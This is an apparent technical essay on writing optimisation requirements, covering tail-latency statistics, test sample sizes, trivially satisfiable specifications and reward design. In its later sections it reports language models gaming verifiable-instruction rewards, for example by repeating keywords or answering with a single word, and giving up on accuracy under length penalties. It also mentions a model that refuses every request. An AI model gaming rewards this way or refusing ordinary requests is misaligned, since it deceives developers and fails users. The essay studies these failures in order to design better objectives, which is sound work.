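The average of the slowest tenth is an attractive statistic for a requirement because it reflects both how many requests are slow and how slow they are. In finance it is usually called expected shortfall or conditional value-at-risk. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness* that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has confirmed that expected shortfall will replace a percentile as the standard measure of market risk.

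Gneiting showed that the tail average is not elicitable. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, gives a short proof of the rule behind this result, which can be applied to the search service. A second service that takes 525 ms for every request would have the same average over its slowest tenth as the search service, 525 ms. If some loss targeted the tail average, 525 would be the best prediction for both services. If equal numbers of requests from the two were pooled, the average loss for any prediction would be the mean of its average losses on the two services, so 525 would also be the best prediction for the pool. But a quarter of the pool's slowest tenth takes 1,000 ms and the rest takes 525 ms, so the pool's tail average is 643.75 ms. The loss would give the wrong answer for the pool, so no loss can target the tail average.

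There is a way round this. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the tail average and the matching percentile are elicitable as a pair, provided that the mean is finite and the percentile unique. Other researchers had conjectured that pairs of this kind were generally impossible. Fissler, Merz and Wüthrich (2021), in *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression*, describe a family of suitable losses. For positive times, one of the simplest is

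$$L(t;v,e)=\frac{1}{e}\left(v+\frac{\max(t-v,0)}{1-\tau}\right)+\ln e$$

where v is the predicted percentile and e the predicted tail average. In the example, with τ = 0.9 and v = 50, the bracket averages 525, which leaves 525/e + ln e. This is 7.304 at e = 400, 7.263 at e = 525 and 7.301 at e = 700, so the correct tail average has the lowest loss.

Someone who wants to predict a tail average therefore needs a model with two outputs, and should compare rival models on both together. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) uses a joint loss for this purpose in finance, instead of simulating many further futures from each point in time to measure the risk there.

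Yu and colleagues instead fit the percentile first, using the pinball loss, and then fit the tail average. Once the percentile is known, the tail average is the ordinary mean of the bracketed quantity, so squared error works. However, the fit is noisy. In the example, the bracket is 50 for a fast request and 9,550 for a slow one, so a few slow requests can dominate. Yu and colleagues limit this with the Huber loss, which grows in proportion to large errors instead of to their squares but introduces some bias. Fissler and colleagues prefer to fit everything at once, since separate steps become awkward when the outputs share parameters, as they often do in a neural network.

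### Predicting a percentile and lowering it

A model trained with the pinball loss can correctly predict that 95% of searches will finish within three seconds without making the service any faster. Lowering the percentile requires changing the service. *The Tail at Scale* describes one such change, in which the software sends a request to a second server if the first has not replied after 10 ms. In a Google benchmark that read 1,000 stored values, this cut the 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 to 74 ms with only 2% more requests.

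People describe the pinball loss as "targeting the 95th percentile", so they can easily make the mistake of using this prediction loss to optimise the service itself. Suppose somebody fixes x at the 200 ms limit and lets an optimiser adjust the service. A service that takes exactly 200 ms for each request has a loss of 0, while one that takes 50 ms has a loss of 0.05 × 150 = 7.5, so the optimiser would slow the service down.

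Letting the optimiser adjust x as well doesn't help. The lowest average pinball loss that any prediction can reach is (1 − τ) times the gap between the tail average and the mean. In the example with τ = 0.9, that is 0.1 × (525 − 97.5) = 42.75, as in the earlier table. A service that takes ten seconds for every request has no gap, so it can reach a loss of zero. The loss lacks a term for the response time itself. A forecaster can leave this term out because predictions don't change how long a request took, but anyone changing the service needs it.

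Adding the term (1 − τ)t to the pinball loss and dividing by 1 − τ gives the formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used to choose investments. With θ for the settings of the service and n recorded requests, the task is

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\ \left\{\eta+\frac{1}{1-\tau}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(t_i(\theta)-\eta,\,0\right)\right\}$$

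For a fixed service, the lowest value of the expression is the tail average, reached when η is the percentile. In the example with τ = 0.9, the expression is 975 at η = 0, 525 at η = 50, 600 at η = 200 and 1,000 at η = 1,000. An optimiser can adjust η and θ together, so it never has to sort the requests to find the slowest tenth. Only requests slower than η affect the slope with respect to θ, so the optimiser concentrates on the tail. This is consistent with the result on elicitability, because an elicitable statistic has to be the *prediction* at which a loss is lowest, and the tail average is the lowest *value* of this expression.

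Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022), in *Superquantiles at Work*, review the use of this method in machine learning, where the aim is usually to reduce a model's error on each example. One advantage they give is that the tail average, unlike a percentile, preserves convexity. If each request's time is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the settings, so is the tail average, and an optimiser cannot get stuck in a valley that is not the lowest. (A neural network's errors usually lack this shape, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.) The tail average also protects somewhat against changes in traffic. The average of the slowest tenth is the highest mean time the service could have if the mix of requests changed but no kind of request became more than ten times as common.

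This protection makes the model less accurate on typical cases. In a small demonstration by Laguel and colleagues, 80% of the data followed one pattern and 20% another. They fitted one model by ordinary least squares and another by minimising the average of the worst tenth of losses. The second model had a lower 95th percentile error than the first (17.83 versus 24.00) but a higher mean error (10.62 versus 7.23).

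A tail average is never lower than the matching percentile. If the slowest 5% of searches average 200 ms or less, then at least 95% finish within 200 ms, so a team can safely use the tail average as a stricter stand-in for the percentile. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000) reports that reducing the tail average with the original method often lowers the percentile too, but this is not guaranteed. In *Superquantile-based learning* (2022), training on the worst 5% or 1% of losses did not lower the 90th percentile on a dataset of Boston house prices. Those objectives measure only losses beyond the 95th or 99th percentile, so reducing them need not lower the 90th.

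### Replacing a threshold

The owner wants 95% of queries to finish within 200 ms, which is a target for a share rather than a tail average. That share gives gradient descent no direction, so the first section replaced it with a surrogate, the average excess over 200 ms. Ehm and colleagues show that the pinball loss is the sum of pass-or-fail losses over all possible thresholds. Each of these losses is flat apart from a single jump, but their sum has a slope. Similarly, the average excess over 200 ms adds up the share of late replies for every limit from 200 ms upwards, so an owner who adopts this surrogate in effect adopts all of those limits, with equal weight.

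A surrogate can stay closer to the original threshold by replacing the jump with a smooth step:

$$s(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-200)/w}}$$

This rises from nearly 0 for fast replies to nearly 1 for slow ones, and w sets how gradual the rise is. The table compares two services under these losses. In service A, 96% of requests take 100 ms and 4% take 1,000 ms. In service B, 90% take 100 ms and 10% take 250 ms.

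| Loss | Service A | Service B | Lower loss |
|--|--|--|--|
| Share over 200 ms | 4% | 10% | A |
| Average excess over 200 ms | 32 ms | 5 ms | B |
| Average of the slowest 5% | 820 ms | 250 ms | B |
| Smooth step, w = 20 ms | 0.046 | 0.098 | A |
| Smooth step, w = 200 ms | 0.402 | 0.396 | B |

Service A meets the owner's goal and service B doesn't, yet three of the four surrogates give B the lower loss. Only the narrow step gives A the lower loss, but for very late replies it is almost as flat as the original threshold. With w = 20, speeding up a reply from 1,000 to 900 ms changes its loss by less than a trillionth, so gradient descent would barely change A's one-second replies. The wide step has a usable slope there, but it gives a loss of 0.38 to a 100 ms reply, which is well within the limit. Losses derived from logical formulas, which a later section covers, involve the same compromise.

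A team can reduce the damage by using the surrogate to search for designs and the original share to choose among them. It should also look at cases where the two disagree. Many owners would prefer service B, where nobody waits longer than a quarter of a second. An owner who does has learned that the threshold was the wrong requirement, which changing the surrogate will not correct.

### How many requests to test

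So far the shares have been known exactly, but a tester sees only a sample. Suppose the owner wants to claim before release that at least 99% of requests finish within 200 ms, and a test run contains no late replies at all. If the true share were only 99%, a run of n independent requests would still have no late replies with probability 0.99^n. For 95% confidence in the claim, this probability must be at most 5%:

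$$0.99^{298}\approx 0.05004,\qquad 0.99^{299}\approx 0.0495$$

The test therefore needs 299 requests with none late. A run of 100 with none late would be weak evidence, because a service that answers exactly 99% of requests on time would achieve that 37% of the time. A claim of 95% on time needs 59 requests with none late, and a claim of 99.9% needs 2,995. If one reply is late, the 99% claim needs 473 requests in total.

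To pass such a test reliably, a service must be much better than the claim. If only 0.5% of its replies are late, half the permitted share, it has a 22% chance of answering 299 requests without a late reply. The calculation also assumes that late replies occur independently, which they often don't. *The Tail at Scale* traces many delays to queues and periodic maintenance jobs, so 299 requests sent during one quiet minute are weak evidence of how the service performs during the rest of the day.

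Tail averages are even harder to check. The slowest 1% of 299 requests is only three. Suppose one request in 10,000 hangs for ten minutes. These requests add about six seconds to the average of the slowest 1%, but 97% of test runs of this size would include none of them. Cutting off every request after two seconds would cap the tail average, as long as the team counts the requests it cuts off as failures. Rare events can require large samples even when a suitable loss exists, which *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own method.

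An optimiser makes a small sample more misleading, because it tries many designs and keeps the one with the best result. If 100 designs each reply late to 1% of requests, and each is tested on its own 299 requests, about five will have no late replies by luck. The optimiser will pick one of those five, but its result is no evidence that it is better than the other 95. The final check needs requests that played no part in the choice.

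## Requirements that can be met by doing nothing useful

Testing with fresh requests exposes a design that passed by luck, but not the blank page described in the first section, which arrives within 200 ms whichever requests the owner picks. The requirement is at fault because it limits how long an answer may take without specifying that the answer must contain anything.

### Permitted systems without a ranking

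If t_s(q) is the time system s takes to answer query q, the 200 ms limit permits the set

$$\mathcal{F}=\{\,s : t_s(q)\le 200\ \text{ms for every query } q\,\}$$

This definition does not rank the members of the set. In the first section's example, where the slowest request took 65 ms per thousand documents, the limit permits any setting from 0 to about 3,077 documents, all of them equally acceptable. An optimiser with no other instructions can stop at whichever it finds first, and if it also has to keep the server bill down, it will choose zero. To avoid this, somebody has to add a quantity U that says which permitted systems are better:

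$$s^{*}\in\arg\max_{s\in\mathcal{F}}\ U(s)$$

If U is the number of documents examined, the best permitted setting is 3,077 and the blank page comes last.

In *SLO-Guard*, Lysenstøen (2026) tunes a language model server by permitting only configurations that stay within two latency limits and a memory limit and do not crash. Crashing needs its own condition because a configuration can produce good measurements before it crashes partway through a test. Among the permitted configurations, the aim is to maximise goodput, here the amount of text produced per second for requests that met the latency limits. In the main experiment, the limits alone did little to separate fast configurations from slow ones. All 150 trials satisfied them, yet the average request took a second or longer in 62 trials, compared with about 470 ms for the best configurations.

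An empty reply adds nothing to goodput, but goodput doesn't depend on the content of a reply. One of the eight settings, quantization, stores the model's numbers less precisely. This can make answers worse, and goodput would not reflect the drop in quality.

### Fast errors

An owner would soon notice a blank page for everyone. It is harder to notice a service that fails only some of its users. Take the service from the previous section, which answers 95% of requests in 50 ms and 5% in 1,000 ms, and suppose that it learns to recognise the slow requests and answers them with an error message after 1 ms. The mean becomes

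$$0.95\times 50+0.05\times 1=47.55\ \text{ms}$$

and every response arrives well within 200 ms, although one user in twenty now gets nothing.

| Measure | Slow answers | Fast errors |
|--|--|--|
| Mean response time | 97.5 ms | 47.55 ms |
| 99th percentile | 1,000 ms | 50 ms |
| Average of the slowest tenth | 525 ms | 50 ms |
| Responses within 200 ms, as a share of all responses | 95% | 100% |
| Correct answers within 200 ms, as a share of correct answers | 95% | 100% |
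| Correct answers within 200 ms, as a share of all requests | 95% | 95% |

Only the last measure gives the trick no credit. The denominator has to include every request that users made. Leaving the errors out of the calculation, as in the fifth row, still rewards the trick because it removes the failed requests from the denominator too.

*Monitoring Distributed Systems*, another chapter of Google's handbook, warns that a server that has lost its database may return errors very quickly, so including them in the response times gives misleading figures. It recommends tracking the response times of failed requests separately rather than discarding them, because a slow error is even worse for the user than a fast one.

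Servers often have a good reason to send fast errors. Yanacek explains in *Using load shedding to avoid overload* that Amazon's services reject some requests when they approach overload, so that they can answer the rest in time. If a service rejects 60% of its traffic, its median response time is the time it takes to reject a request, which can look excellent even when successful requests are very slow. Amazon's teams therefore keep failed requests out of their latency figures.

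The share of all requests answered correctly and on time can distinguish rejections that help other requests succeed from those that don't. Suppose a service that can handle 500 requests per second receives 600. If accepting all of them pushes every reply past the 200 ms limit, the share is 0%. Rejecting 100 and answering the other 500 on time raises it to 83%. In the earlier example, the errors did not help any other request succeed, so the share stayed at 95%.

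Some measuring tools now count failed requests against the server. NVIDIA's *Benchmark Goodput with AIPerf* describes a tool for testing language model servers, which divides the number of good requests by the total number of requests, including errors. According to the documentation, a server that rejects requests under load should not get a perfect score just because the requests it served were fast. If a test attempts no requests, the tool reports 0. Reporting a perfect score instead would let a test that never ran pass, even though in logic "every reply is fast" holds when there are no replies (vacuous satisfaction, covered in a later section).

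The number of good requests per second can be high even when many other requests fail, so it needs more safeguards than the share of requests that are good. *When Does Decomposition Help?* (2026) counts successful requests that meet two latency limits, and rejects any configuration with an error rate above 1%. It also rejects configurations whose delays keep growing during the test, because a short test can end before a lengthening queue does visible harm.

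One of the sample indicators in Google's workbook is the share of all calls that succeed in under 100 ms. Its longer worked example, a mobile game, instead has separate targets, requiring 97% of requests to succeed and 90% to take less than 450 ms. The 3% that may fail count towards the 90% if they fail quickly, so the two targets together guarantee only that 87% of requests are both successful and fast. A team that needs 90% of requests to be both has to set that as a single target.

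Each of these scores also depends on what counts as success. A response from the game's servers counts as successful unless it carries a server error code, so a blank page with a success code would pass both targets. Google's monitoring chapter calls such a response an implicit error and notes that only an end-to-end test, which checks the content as a user would see it, can detect it. For search, the workbook suggests measuring the share of results that drew on the entire collection of documents. This would catch a service that saves time by searching a tenth of its index, but not one that searches everything and ranks the results badly.

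### What the combined score still ignores

The combined score is 95% whether the server answers late or returns an error, so it neither rewards nor penalises giving an error to a user who would have waited a second for an answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*, point out that dropping late requests can even raise goodput, since it frees the server to finish others on time. An optimiser would therefore abandon any request as soon as it was certain to be late. They argue that this is unacceptable for users, who lose more from an abandoned request than from a slow one.

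Wang and colleagues found another trick in limits on the longest gap between the pieces of text that a chatbot sends. Suppose a server sends ten words quickly and then stalls for a second. The gap breaks the limit, even though the user may not notice it because there is still text to read. The server could comply by holding back finished words and releasing them evenly. Its score would improve even though no word would arrive earlier and several would arrive later. Wang and colleagues instead give each word a deadline based on how fast the user reads, so that sending a word early never makes the next deadline stricter. Their version of goodput counts the text a user receives and subtracts a penalty for time spent waiting with nothing to read, so late answers keep some value.

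A simple version for the search service might give a correct answer 1 point if it arrives within 200 ms and half a point if it arrives later. The service with slow answers would then score 97.5% and the one with fast errors 95%. Somebody has to choose how much a late answer is worth, and that value determines how many late answers the optimiser will give up to get one more on time.

### Classifiers that never change their answer

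Requirements other than speed can have the same gap. Classifiers are often required to be stable, meaning that a tiny change to the input, such as a few altered pixels, should not change the answer. In symbols, f(x′) = f(x) whenever x′ is close enough to x. A classifier that labels every image "cat" meets this requirement, however large the change.

Requirements for equal treatment can fail in the same way. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 600 in group A and 400 in group B would repay. A program that rejects everyone approves 0% of both groups, and the rates are still equal if we compare only the applicants who would repay, or only those who would not. The program would fail a requirement of equal accuracy, because rejecting everyone is correct for 40% of group A and 60% of group B. But if the same number in each group would repay, it would meet that requirement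 too.

A language model that refuses every request meets the requirement never to give a harmful answer. Adding more prohibitions doesn't help, because a system that does nothing breaks none of them. The developer also has to require the system to do something, such as answer 95% of ordinary, harmless requests. A model that complies with every request would meet that requirement, so the developer still needs the prohibition on harmful answers.

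A program can meet a recall requirement without doing anything useful by returning every image. In Berry's stop-sign example, returning all 1,000 images gives perfect recall, although only 20% of them contain a sign. Requiring a minimum precision above 20% rules this out, but a precision requirement alone would allow a program that returns only the one image it rates most likely to contain a sign.

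### Rewarding only what a program can check

Language model training gives direct evidence of what an optimiser does with such a gap. People often attach conditions to a request, such as a maximum length or a list of words to include, and a short program can check many of these. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) used such checks as a reward. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training then makes answers that meet more conditions more likely. The paper introduced 29 new types of condition for training, called IFTrain, and 58 others for testing, called IFBench.

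The training raised the IFBench score of one model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from 25.5 to 44.6, but the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also asked for at least 972 words, several highlighted passages and some unrelated keywords, including "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model repeated the keywords over and over in bold type. The minimum length didn't prevent this, because repeated words count towards it.

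In *LIFT*, a study from AI21 Labs, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tracked the failure as it developed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on IFTrain. An answer earned 1 if it met every condition and 1/256 otherwise, whether or not it addressed the request. Every ten training steps, they checked 200 answers to prompts not used in training. The median answer was 114 words long at the start. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum and the median had fallen to 28.5 words, and by step 390 it was 18. The share of answers that scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words was 28.5% at step 180 and 38% at step 390. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times, the model answered only "China" and earned full marks.

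For comparison, the team trained the same model on its own tasks, LIFT-Train. Each task is to write a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and to meet conditions attached to particular sections. A program checks some conditions, such as "write in German" or "use the word 'tournament' at least three times". Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, judges whether sections meet the other conditions, which specify what they must discuss. During this run, the median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring answer had fewer than 30 words.

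Part of that difference could come from the tasks, because a request for a document invites a longer answer than a sum does. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on a version without outlines, in which the conditions apply to the whole answer, as in IFTrain. The answers did not collapse there either. The researchers acknowledge that the topics still differed from IFTrain's, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the content requirements, but they are the most likely explanation.

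Content requirements can give a model a reason to write about the subject even when they don't dominate the reward. Goldstein and colleagues' formula gives 10% of the score for following the outline and 90% for all other conditions, including checkable rules such as the language. In a section with two content conditions and two checkable ones, German gibberish with "tournament" in it three times would earn half the marks available for those four, although Goldstein and colleagues write that a response which satisfies every formatting rule without being a meaningful document scores close to zero. A model can still double those marks by writing about the subject, whereas under IFTrain's reward it had nothing left to gain.

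The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100, before training and after 180 steps.

| Test | Before | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT-Train |
|--|--|--|--|
| IFEval (checkable conditions) | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench (checkable conditions) | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench (the team's own test) | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF (conditions written by experts) | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (mixed conditions) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

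Each kind of training mainly improved performance on tests that resembled it. On the last two tests, which resemble neither training set, scores changed by less than two points, which is much weaker evidence than the collapse in length. The large gain on LIFT-Bench is hard to interpret because it uses the same scoring function and judge as the training reward.

That judge is lenient. People examined 305 pairs of a condition and a passage and found that the passage failed the condition in 78. Gemma passed 45 of those 78, and its macro-F1, which averages performance on passes and failures, was 0.73 out of 1. When it had to find the relevant passage in the whole document, it passed 68 of the 78. The team had neither trained the judge for this work nor adjusted its pass mark to match human decisions. A model trained against it could therefore learn to write passages that look relevant but omit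 what the condition requires. Such answers would be long, so a length check would not catch them.

### A repair with its own trivial solution

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in five model set-ups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After training on checkable conditions alone, the models met the conditions in 45% of IFBench prompts, up from 27%, but the quality of their answers, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. One trained model, asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, replied "config". A large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also did this. It gave a good explanation in reply to one request, but when the request also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check.

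Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward leaves out. For a request x, conditions c and answer y,

$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid y,x)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x)$$

The first term on the right reflects whether the answer meets the conditions, which is what the checking program rewards. The second is how plausible the answer is as a reply to the request alone, and the reward omits it. The third does not depend on the answer. "Config" scores perfectly on the first term but very low on the second.

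Yoon and colleagues tried to fix this on the smallest model by adding the second term to the reward, using the model's own probabilities from before training, but the new term also had a trivial solution. The model learned to repeat phrases, because repeated text is very predictable and so gets a high probability. Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, and the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens (words or parts of words).

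Their final method limits how much the model can gain from predictability. It gives a small bonus to answers that are at least as probable as the original model's answer with the conditions, and no more probable than its answer without them. Answers above that range earn nothing. The share of prompts whose conditions the models met rose to 35%, a smaller gain than before, and quality was 4.59, slightly above its starting level. Pyatkin and colleagues had earlier tried adding a bonus or penalty based on a second model's rating of the answer. This restored most of the lost quality on AlpacaEval 2, bringing the score to 31.6, but lowered the IFBench score to 30. In both cases, some of the improvement under the original reward disappeared once poor answers no longer received full marks.

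### The word-count contest

Programmers knew this problem long before they trained models. *I can make it arbitrarily fast*, a 2009 Microsoft blog post, recalls a story that Mary Shaw told a class at Carnegie Mellon University more than 25 years earlier. The details are second-hand, and the blogger is unsure of some of them. The computer science faculty held a yearly contest for the fastest program, and one year graduate students had to find the ten most common words in the Declaration of Independence.

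Most entrants wrote a program that counted every word and then made it as fast as they could. One student's program just printed the ten most common words, which the student had worked out beforehand, and the judges disqualified it. The winner guessed correctly that the ten most common words would all appear early in the text, so the winning program kept counts for only some of the words.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the judges had been fair. One pointed out that the winning program would fail if the document ended with a new word repeated a thousand times, so it too depended on knowing the text. If the judges allowed that, this reader argued, they should have allowed the printed answer. Others thought the printed answer was the best solution, since the task named one document whose text never changes. One said that working out answers in advance and storing them is normal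 in real software.

The disqualified student met the contest's requirement as it was worded. A requirement about one fixed document has one correct output, and printing it is the fastest way to comply. The judges evidently wanted a method that would work on other texts, but had not said so. One reader suggested a rule that the program must get at least eight of the ten words right on a text the students haven't seen. The printed answer would almost certainly fail, but the winner's method might pass because the rule explicitly allows up to two wrong words.

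A search service can legitimately save time by storing the results of a query that thousands of people type every hour, and users lose nothing as long as the results are fresh. Storing results becomes a trivial solution when the service answers a query about today's news with last week's results. To separate the two cases, the requirement has to state how old a result may be.

### Write the laziest system that passes

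Anyone can test a requirement before giving it to an optimiser by describing the laziest system that would meet it and asking what its users would miss. The answer is usually the next thing to add to the requirement. For the search service, a few rounds might go like this:

| Requirement | Laziest system that passes | What users would miss |
|--|--|--|
| Every query gets a reply within 200 ms | A blank page | Any results |
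| Every query gets ten results within 200 ms | The same ten pages for everyone | Any connection with the query |
| Every query gets ten pages containing its words within 200 ms | The first ten such pages it finds | The best pages |
| 95% of all queries get, within 200 ms, at least eight of the ten results that a slow, complete search would return | An error for the hardest 5% of queries | Answers to unusual questions |

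The lazy system is worth building and running through the scoring program the optimiser will use. It seldom takes more than a few lines of code. The written requirement may cover all requests while the program divides by only the successful ones, and only a run will expose the difference. For a classifier, the lazy system gives the most common label every time. For a language model, it might refuse everything, repeat the keywords or reply with one word. If any lazy system scores nearly as well as a serious attempt, the score is not ready for an optimiser.

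The test can only find lazy systems that somebody thinks of, and an optimiser may find others, such as one that repeats phrases, as in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. The test therefore needs repeating whenever the reward changes, and people need to read some of the highest-scoring outputs during training. The owner can stop adding requirements once they would be willing to run the laziest system that passes. In the last row of the table, that depends on who sends the hardest 5% of queries. An error may be fine if those queries are mostly automated nonsense, but the owner needs another row if they make up all the queries in one language.

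## Combining speed with quality and cost

A requirement that covers both the quality of the results and the response time involves a trade-off, because examining more documents improves the results but takes longer and needs more servers. Suppose the owner of the search service can choose among four designs, all within the $10,000 monthly budget (the figures are illustrative). Quality is the average share of a slow, complete search's ten results that the service also returns.

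| Design | Response time | Quality | Servers per month |
|--|--|--|--|
| A | 50 ms | 50% | $4,000 |
| B | 150 ms | 80% | $6,000 |
| C | 190 ms | 85% | $9,500 |
| D | 400 ms | 95% | $9,800 |

A is the fastest and cheapest, and D gives the best results. Which design wins depends on how the owner combines the goals.

| Method | What the owner supplies | Rule in this example | Choice |
|--|--|--|--|
| Weighted sum | An exchange rate between the goals | One point of quality is worth 5 ms or $500 | B |
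| One goal under limits | A limit for every other goal | Best quality within 200 ms and $10,000 | C |
| Strict priority order | A ranking of the goals | Speed first, then quality, then cost | A |
| Product | The level of each goal that counts as zero | Quality times speed, where speed falls from 1 at 0 ms to 0 at 500 ms | B |

A priority order is the simplest method for the owner, who only has to rank the goals. But a lower goal counts only when the higher ones tie, and measured response times almost never tie. If speed comes first, a 50 ms design beats a 51 ms design even if its results are far worse, and a blank page beats both because it loads faster. Owners can avoid this by turning the top goal into a threshold, as in "within 200 ms, then the best quality", which amounts to setting a limit.

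Limits are easy to state, but savings beyond them don't count, so C is chosen here even though B is only five points lower in quality and saves 40 ms and $3,500 a month. C would also be chosen over a design with 95% quality at 201 ms. If the limits are too tight, no design meets them all.

A product depends on the proportional change in each factor, so doubling one makes up for halving the other. The geometric mean of two factors is the square root of their product, so it ranks designs the same way. If either factor is zero, the product is zero, which puts the blank page last. But a high factor can still make up for one close to zero. For example, a speed of 0.9 with a quality of 0.1 ties with 0.3 for both. The choice also depends on where the speed score reaches zero. If the owner decides that a reply becomes worthless at 300 ms instead of 500 ms, the choice changes from B to A.

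### A weight is an exchange rate

Weighted sums are the usual choice in machine learning because they give the optimiser a single number. Language models that reason before answering are a good test of them. These models write out intermediate steps one token at a time, so each extra token costs time and money, and developers often subtract a small charge per token from the reward:

$$\text{reward}=\text{accuracy}-\lambda\times\text{tokens}$$

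Suppose a model can reason for 800 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or guess in 5 tokens and be right 5% of the time. Guessing earns more when

$$0.05-5\lambda>0.60-800\lambda,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda>\frac{0.55}{795}\approx 0.0007$$

At λ = 0.0006, the reward is 0.12 for reasoning and 0.047 for guessing. At λ = 0.0007, it is 0.04 for reasoning and 0.0465 for guessing. Such a small penalty per token matters because a point of accuracy adds only 0.01 to the reward. At λ = 0.0007, losing a point raises the reward if it saves more than about 14 tokens. Guessing loses 55 points but saves 795 tokens, enough to offset a loss of almost 56 points.

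On hard questions, a smaller length penalty is enough to make guessing the better strategy. If 800 tokens of reasoning raise the chance of success only from 5% to 15%, guessing wins once λ exceeds about 0.00013. A penalty of 0.0003 per token would therefore teach the model to reason about typical questions and guess on hard ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the Adaptive Length Penalty, which estimates how hard each question is from the model's success rate and reduces the penalty per token on harder ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead penalises steps that do little to make the correct answer more likely, and reports 56.3% shorter reasoning with a 4.3% gain in accuracy.

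*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shows what a badly chosen flat charge can do. The experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token, so a point of accuracy was worth only two tokens. After 50 training steps, the average answer to a set of school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the reward's own arithmetic the model had improved:

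$$0.539-0.005\times 78.4=0.147,\qquad 0.356-0.005\times 29.4=0.209$$

The original model would have scored higher than the trained one with any penalty below about 0.0037. The paper reports only one penalty, as a baseline for its own method, so a smaller penalty might have worked well.

Finding the right weight can take a lot of computation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position* (2025) that a weight has no meaning by itself, since it depends on the units and scale of the terms in the sum. If the owner of the search service starts recording times in seconds instead of milliseconds, the weight on time has to be a thousand times larger to have the same effect. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and a systematic search for a weight that achieved this took seven full training runs.

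### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

A developer can remove the incentive to guess by paying for brevity only when the answer is right. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B. Apart from a fixed bonus for correct formatting, the reward for an answer of ℓ tokens, with a maximum of L, was

$$r=\begin{cases}1+0.3\,(1-\ell/L) & \text{if correct}\\[2pt] -\beta\,(1-\ell/L) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

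With β = 0, a wrong answer gets no reward at any length, so the reward is correctness multiplied by a brevity factor between 1 and 1.3. In the worked example, guessing averages at most 0.05 × 1.3 = 0.065, while reasoning averages at least 0.60. A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, but the average reward does not strictly prioritise accuracy over brevity. A model that is right 60% of the time at the maximum length averages 0.60, while one that is right 50% of the time in almost no tokens averages nearly 0.65.

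The untrained model solved 88.8% of MATH-500 problems, using an average of 5,553 tokens. After 1,200 steps with β = 0, one run scored 84.4% with 2,255 tokens. A second run, differing only in its random starting conditions, collapsed to 59.6% with 591 tokens. With β = 0.01, a penalty thirty times weaker than the brevity bonus, the model fell to 65.8% with 901 tokens. Two runs with larger values of β also collapsed.

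Lee and colleagues trace the collapses to how the training method, GRPO, uses the reward. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division makes these differences as large as those between right and wrong answers in another group. The bonus of 0.3 cancels out, so a bonus of 0.003 would push just as hard towards shorter answers. In such groups, training no longer applies the trade-off between correctness and length that the developer specified.

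Their case against penalising wrong answers is weaker. They assume that a longer wrong answer is penalised more, but their printed formula penalises a *shorter* one more. All three runs that isolate the penalty collapsed, but so did one of the two without it, and these are too few runs to settle the cause. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) provides some support, reporting higher accuracy and shorter answers when a length reward applied only to correct answers than when it applied to all answers. Lee and colleagues kept the correct-only bonus but made it shrink when accuracy drops. This version used 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500 than the untrained model, with similar accuracy.

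### Compromises that no weights choose

Even a perfectly tuned weight can miss the system that people want. Suppose three systems have these scores for speed and quality, where w is the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on quality:

| System | Speed | Quality | Weighted sum | Product |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Thorough | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0 |

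Suppose a weighted sum gives speed a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w. A fast system that scores 1 on speed and 0 on quality gets a total of w, and an accurate system with the opposite scores gets 1 − w. At least one of these totals is always 0.5 or more, so a middle system that scores below 0.5 on both measures never wins, whatever the weight. If the specification instead requires quality of at least 0.4 and then maximises speed, the fast system is ruled out and the middle system wins, provided it meets that minimum. Multiplying speed by quality also selects the middle system, because the other two score zero.

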